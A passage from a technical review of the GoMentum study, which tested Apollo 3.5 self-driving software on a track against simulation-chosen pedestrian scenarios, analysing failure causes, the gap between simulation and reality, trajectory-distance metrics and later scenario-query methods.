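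The result also depends partly on where the limit lies. In the first run of F2, the minimum distance was 2.44 m, 6 cm below the 2.5 m limit. With a limit of 2.4 m, four of the eight runs of simulated-unsafe tests would count as unsafe instead of five, and the probability from Fisher's test would rise from 0.009 to about 0.03. Fremont and colleagues report that they logged accurate GPS trajectories for only four track runs, so a margin of 6 cm deserves little trust. If only collisions counted as unsafe, there would be one in eight runs against none in 15, which is no real evidence of a difference.

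Most of the runs were safe, so predicting "safe" every time would have been right for 17 of the 23. The simulations were right for 19. They were useful because they identified the two test cases where most of the failures occurred. But 14 safe runs out of 15, or 93.3%, is not good enough to guarantee safety, since a car that came too close to one pedestrian in 15 would be unacceptable.

### The missing comparison group

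All seven test cases came from the simulated search. The team ran no tests chosen at random or by an experienced tester, so the results can't show that choosing tests by simulation finds more failures than choosing them in other ways.

Roughly 1.3% to 7.8% of random track runs would be unsafe. This estimate assumes that the 2% of tests that are unsafe in simulation fail on the track 62.5% of the time, as F1 and F2 did. It also assumes that the other 98% fail at a rate between zero, as in the robustly safe runs, and 6.7%, as in all the simulated-safe runs together. On average, there would be 0.1 to 0.6 failures in eight random runs, compared with five in the eight runs of F1 and F2.

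This is a good argument for choosing tests by simulation instead of at random, though it depends on failure rates from very few runs. Tests designed by experienced testers would be a stronger baseline, and might have failed as often as F1 and F2. Eight runs of such tests would have taken less than about two hours on a track that was already set up, and would have been more informative than several of the runs the team made.

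In their webinar slides, Seshia and colleagues say the tools can "reduce expense of real-world testing by orders of magnitude". By the estimate above, the simulated search would need 8 to 50 times fewer track runs per failure than random testing. That is closer to one order of magnitude than several, and it excludes the half day of set-up, which is the same however the testers choose their tests. The saving compared with tests chosen by an expert is unknown.

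### Why the car came too close

To find out what had gone wrong, Fremont and colleagues replayed the data from the unsafe runs in Dreamview, a tool that displays what Apollo perceives, predicts and plans. They found three kinds of failure:

- **Planning (four runs):** in the second run of F1, the third and fourth runs of F2 and the first run of M3, Apollo alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking, that is, going first.
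- **Perception (one run):** in the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.
- **Prediction (one run):** in the first run of F2, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, so moving forward seemed safe.

Having the pedestrian hesitate is a good way to provoke the planning failure. Going first looks possible when the pedestrian stops, but yielding looks better once they move again. Either plan can be safe if the car sticks to it, but a car that keeps switching may edge into the pedestrian's path and stop there. The minimum distance may also have varied so much between runs of the same test case because a small difference in timing could decide which plan the car followed.

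The perception failure fits the way the car crept forward before the collision. Seshia and colleagues say that Apollo "lost track of the pedestrian several times". Whenever the dummy disappeared from Apollo's list of obstacles, the planner would have treated the road ahead as clear.

Fremont and colleagues label these causes as hypotheses. They didn't correct one module and repeat the run to see whether the car then behaved safely. More than one module may have contributed. In the collision, for instance, a planner that waited a few seconds after the car lost track of a pedestrian might have prevented the accident despite the perception failure.

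The argument for transfer is incomplete because the study does not report what caused the failures in simulation, and a test case can fail there and on the track for different reasons. The two unsafe track runs of F1 had different causes, so if F1 failed in simulation for a single reason, at least one of the track runs failed for a different reason. This may not matter much for choosing track tests, because the test still exposed a real problem. But a developer who fixed only the fault seen in simulation could leave in place the one that caused the collision.

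Apollo 3.5 was the newest version the car's hardware supported, but it was more than a year old when the study appeared in March 2020. Fremont and colleagues stress that they weren't trying to find fault with Apollo. Their diagnoses apply to this version on this car, and later versions may have fixed some of these faults or added others.

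## Evidence from comparing simulated and real behaviour

### Simulating four track runs again

A person started the dummy by hand at GoMentum, so the timings on the track did not exactly match the planned ones. Fremont and colleagues therefore took the four runs with accurate GPS logs and simulated them again, using the actual delay, walking distance and hesitation time from the track. A perfect simulator would then reproduce the track run. They simulated each run five times with identical settings.

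Any remaining difference must have another cause. The study lists several suspects:

- **Starting position:** a GPS error may have put the real car in a slightly different place.
- **Movement:** the simulator may leave out some of the physics of the car or the pedestrian.
- **Sensor input:** the simulated lidar may produce fewer points than the real one, and the camera images are synthetic.
- **Timing:** Apollo ran on one computer in the car and on different hardware in the simulations.

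The researchers did not measure how much each of these contributed. They note that even a small rendering detail could change what Apollo's perception module detects.

Plots of two of the runs show simulated and real paths that largely overlap, with some visible differences. In the simulator, Apollo would not drive from the real car's starting position, so the team moved the simulated car slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real Lincoln, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model the effect of a slight uphill slope.

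### Two measures of distance between traces

Fremont and colleagues compared the simulated and real traces using two measures, one for the worst moment of a run and one for the whole run. Both measures first line up the traces in time, because otherwise a car that follows the right path a second late would appear to be in the wrong place throughout.

The Skorokhod metric measures the worst deviation. Let *x*(*t*) and *y*(*t*) be the car's positions in the two traces. A retiming *r* pairs each time *t* in the first trace with a time *r*(*t*) in the second, without ever running backwards. The distance is

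D(*x*, *y*) = the smallest possible value, over all retimings *r*, of max( largest |*r*(*t*) − *t*| , largest ‖*x*(*t*) − *y*(*r*(*t*))‖ ).

The first term is the largest shift in time, and the second is the largest remaining gap in space. In the study's units, a one-second shift counts as much as a one-metre gap.

Dynamic time warping measures the average deviation. It pairs up the recorded points of the two traces in order, and may pair one point with several others. In a simplified form, the normalized distance is

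DTW(*x*, *y*) = the smallest possible value, over all such pairings, of (1/K) Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ‖,

where K is the number of pairs. Shifts in time cost nothing here. For a car driving in a straight line, with 100 recorded points, the two measures behave as follows:

| Difference between the traces | Skorokhod | Normalized time warping |
|---|---|---|
| One point is 1 m to the side | 1 | 0.01 |
| Every point is 1 m to the side | 1 | 1 |
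| Same path, but one second later | at most 1 | about 0 |

### How far apart the traces were

The study gives average distances only for the car's path. "Track to simulation" compares the real run with its five resimulations, and "between simulations" compares the five with each other.

| Track run | Skorokhod, track to simulation | Skorokhod, between simulations | Time warping, track to simulation | Time warping, between simulations |
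|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, run 2 | 5.85 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| "S3", run 3 | 5.05 | 2.83 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| F1, run 1 | 10.88 | 3.67 | 1.39 | 0.37 |
| F1, run 3 | 5.08 | 3.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

There was no test case S3, so the second row is probably a misprint for the third run of S1 or M3.

On average, the simulated car was about a metre from the matching position of the real one, but at its worst it was off by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, and we can't tell which from the metric. In the first run of F1, for example, a simulated car that waited for a different length of time before creeping forward could be many seconds out while staying on the right path.

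Some of the gap may come from Apollo rather than the simulator. For the third run of F1, the largest deviation between track and simulation was only about 1.5 times the largest between identical simulations. The average deviations are harder to attribute to Apollo, since they were 3.5 to 6.4 times larger between track and simulation than between simulations. A systematic error such as the sharper turn would have this effect. It would have helped to know how much repeated track runs differed from each other, but the study doesn't report this.

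The paper also doesn't report how close the resimulated cars came to the pedestrian, so we can't tell whether the collision in F1 happened again once the simulator had the correct timings. Whether the car hits the pedestrian matters more for choosing track tests than the shape of its path.

### Why these distances don't support a guarantee

Fremont and colleagues chose the Skorokhod metric because a small enough distance would let them carry a proven property over from simulation to the road. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) shows that two traces a small distance apart satisfy closely related formulas in a timed temporal logic, so a property that holds for one trace also holds for the other with slightly looser numerical limits.

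For the pedestrian test, the idea is to add a safety margin in simulation. Suppose someone had shown that the real car is never more than δ metres from its simulated position. If the simulated car always stays more than 2.5 + δ metres from the pedestrian, the real car must stay more than 2.5 metres away.

A simplified calculation, which is not in the study, shows how far the results are from this. The smallest track-to-simulation distance in the table is 5.05. If all of it were distance in space, the simulated car would need a clearance of more than 2.5 + 5.05 = 7.55 m, but none of the seven test cases had more than 5.95 m. A timing error of 5.05 seconds could put a pedestrian walking at 1 m/s another 5.05 m from the expected place, which would raise the required clearance to 12.6 m.

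Even for S2, the test case with the most clearance, δ would have to be below 3.45 m. The five identical resimulations of F1's first run differed from each other by 3.67 on average. With that much variation, the result of one simulation could not even guarantee the result of the next.

A guarantee also requires a bound on the distance for every run in the scenario. The study has only four measurements, each an average over five simulations, so the distance could be larger in another run.

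Most verdicts from simulation could still match the track results, because a real car that stops five metres earlier than the simulated one is also safe.

### Identical simulations with different results

The LGSVL Simulator is deterministic, meaning that the same commands produce the same run, but Apollo did not always send the same commands. Fremont and colleagues attribute this either to the asynchronous connection between the simulator and Apollo, in which the two do not wait for each other at every step, or to Apollo itself.

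A small difference in timing could make Apollo go first instead of yielding. The car then moves differently, which changes its next sensor data, and the two runs diverge further.

Variation between simulation runs also affects the original search, because the method treats each test case as having a single simulated result. F1 counted as unsafe because the simulated car came 27 cm too close, but another simulation of F1 might have been safe. Simulating each test case repeatedly would give an estimate of its chance of failure.

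Fremont and colleagues suggest using the variation to choose tests. Test cases with little variation should be easier to reproduce on the track, while those with a lot may show that the driving software is too sensitive to small changes. Both seem worth running, since the first is better for checking the simulator and the second for finding faults in Apollo.

The four resimulated runs provide little support for the first half of this suggestion, though four are too few to show a pattern either way. S1's second run varied least between simulations but had the second-largest gap between simulation and track. F1's first run varied most and had the largest gap.

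Testers could repeat only the promising cases without adding much simulation time. Simulating all 1,294 test cases five times would take about 43 to 63 hours at the speed Viswanadha and colleagues later reported, but repeating 50 promising cases five times would take about two hours.

### Errors in both directions with a small car

At GoMentum, errors in the experiment are hard to separate from errors in the simulator. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes a later laboratory experiment with much better control. Motion-capture cameras located a small model car on indoor tracks to within a millimetre.

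Researchers compared real driving with three kinds of test. In pure simulation, both the car and its sensor data were virtual. In "vehicle-in-the-loop" tests, a real car moved around a room, but its driving software received simulated sensor data. In "mixed reality" tests, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added.

The car had two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, and the other a modular system, like a much simpler Apollo, that found obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. On an easy course, neither system failed in any kind of test. The other courses gave these failures:

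| Driving system and course | Real driving | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles on and after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

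Pure simulation produced failures that never happened in reality and missed others that did. The same simulator underestimated the neural network's performance on one course and overestimated it in another room, so no fixed correction would have removed the error.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested a suspected cause directly, which was not done at GoMentum. They gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, bypassing its perception. The real car then completed all eight runs, as did the simulated one, and the average distance between their paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The failures had therefore come from perception, which worked better in the simulator than on the real car.

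The simulated model car, like the simulated Lincoln, turned too sharply. Its left turning radius was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. This large error caused no wrong verdicts in tests that did not involve perception. That is a reason to examine the lidar data before the steering when improving the GoMentum simulation, although results from a model car may not apply to a Lincoln.

With so few runs, a split at least as uneven as 0 of 8 against 4 of 8, in the same direction, would occur about 4% of the time even if simulation and reality had the same failure rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but to a different degree.

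Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real tests on every course. They need a real car, so they can't replace a search through 1,294 test cases, but they could be used between the search and the final track tests. At GoMentum, the team could have added a virtual pedestrian to the Lincoln's real lidar data. A computer could then have started the pedestrian moving when the car reached a chosen distance, as the team had originally wanted, and hitting the pedestrian would have done no damage.

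### Few studies measure several parts of the gap

The small-car experiment could trace failures to perception because it measured sensor data, vehicle movement, driving behaviour and failures together. Few studies measure all four. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it, and sorted their measurements into the same four types. Only 61 studies used at least two types, nine used at least three, and three used all four.

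The GoMentum study, one of the 61, measured safety outcomes and used the distances between trajectories to measure driving behaviour. It did not compare simulated with real sensor data, so it can't show whether, for example, thinner lidar data changed Apollo's decisions.

In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues explain why a single kind of measurement can mislead. More realistic images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a tiny timing error may reverse the verdict when the car is close to the point where it must brake. They want researchers to trace a discrepancy from the sensor data through the car's behaviour to the verdict, and to publish complete counts of agreements and disagreements. These counts should separate "false confidence", where a car passes in simulation and fails in reality, from "false alarms", where the opposite happens. The GoMentum paper's results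 show three false alarms and one case of false confidence in 23 runs. The case of false confidence, M3's first run, matters more for safety because a tester who relied on the simulation would have missed the failure.

The review counts what studies report and does not rank their quality. Some of its classifications are doubtful. For example, it lists the GoMentum study as having no public code or data, although Fremont and colleagues say they put both online.

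### Searching recordings instead of rebuilding scenes

Kim, Fremont and Seshia, who worked on the GoMentum study, soon helped develop a way to avoid the track. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) calls physical reconstruction labour-intensive and not scalable, and cites the GoMentum study as the example. It proposes searching existing recordings of real traffic for scenes like the one that caused a failure in simulation. A developer can then run the car's perception software on the real sensor data and see whether it fails there too.

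The search uses a Scenic program as the query and compares it with a recording's labels, which list the type, position and heading of each object. A labelled scene matches if the program could have generated it, however unlikely that is. If the program places a second car 4 to 10 metres ahead, a scene with a car 7 metres ahead matches, but one with a car 12 metres ahead does not. Each object in the program must correspond to a different object in the scene, but the scene may contain others. The algorithm turns these conditions into equations and inequalities, and a solver checks them one feature at a time.

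Kim and colleagues ran five queries on 700 images from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and asked three people to search the same images by eye. The algorithm found all 49 matches on which the three people agreed, and 20 more. Of the extra matches, 12 were correct ones the people had missed. The other eight were false matches caused by incorrect labels, for instance when a label placed a pedestrian in an intersection but the image showed them on the pavement nearby.

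Each query took between 7 and 40 minutes, and all five together took more than an hour, about as long as a person needed. But computers can search far larger collections without fatigue.

Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, extended the method from still images to recordings over time, which can show behaviour such as a pedestrian walking, stopping and walking on. The opening scene must match as before, and from then on each object must do something the program allows at every step. In their example, a car changes lanes when it comes within a certain distance of a stationary car, drawn at random from 1 to 15 metres. At 20 metres the car must stay in its lane, but at 10 metres it may stay or change lanes, because the random distance could be more or less than 10. The user chooses how many consecutive steps must match.

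The algorithm was right on 16 of 20 short videos, GPT-4o on 12 and Claude 3.5 on nine. The comparison is little help in choosing a tool today, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024 and far stronger models have since replaced both. They also had to work from the images alone, while the algorithm received labels. The algorithm's errors again came from bad labels, such as one that changed from a left turn to a right turn while the car was still turning left.

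The 2025 method by Kim and colleagues also slows down quickly as scenes become more crowded, because it may have to try every way of matching the program's objects to those in the recording. With eight objects there are 40,320 ways, and the search timed out at 10 seconds. The method also handles only behaviour that depends on the current situation, not on earlier events. The hesitant pedestrian stands still for a set number of seconds, which depends on when they stopped, so the GoMentum program would probably need changes to work as a query.

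The method is meant to check whether a failure found in simulation persists in the matching real data, but the experiments in both papers test only whether the search finds the right recordings.

The method could at best detect some of the faults seen at GoMentum. A recording of real pedestrians could show whether Apollo's perception tends to lose track of people who stand still, as it did before the collision. But it could not show the more common fault, in which Apollo switches between yielding and going first, because each switch changes how the car moves and therefore what its sensors record next, while a recording is fixed. Testing for that fault still requires a simulator or a moving car.
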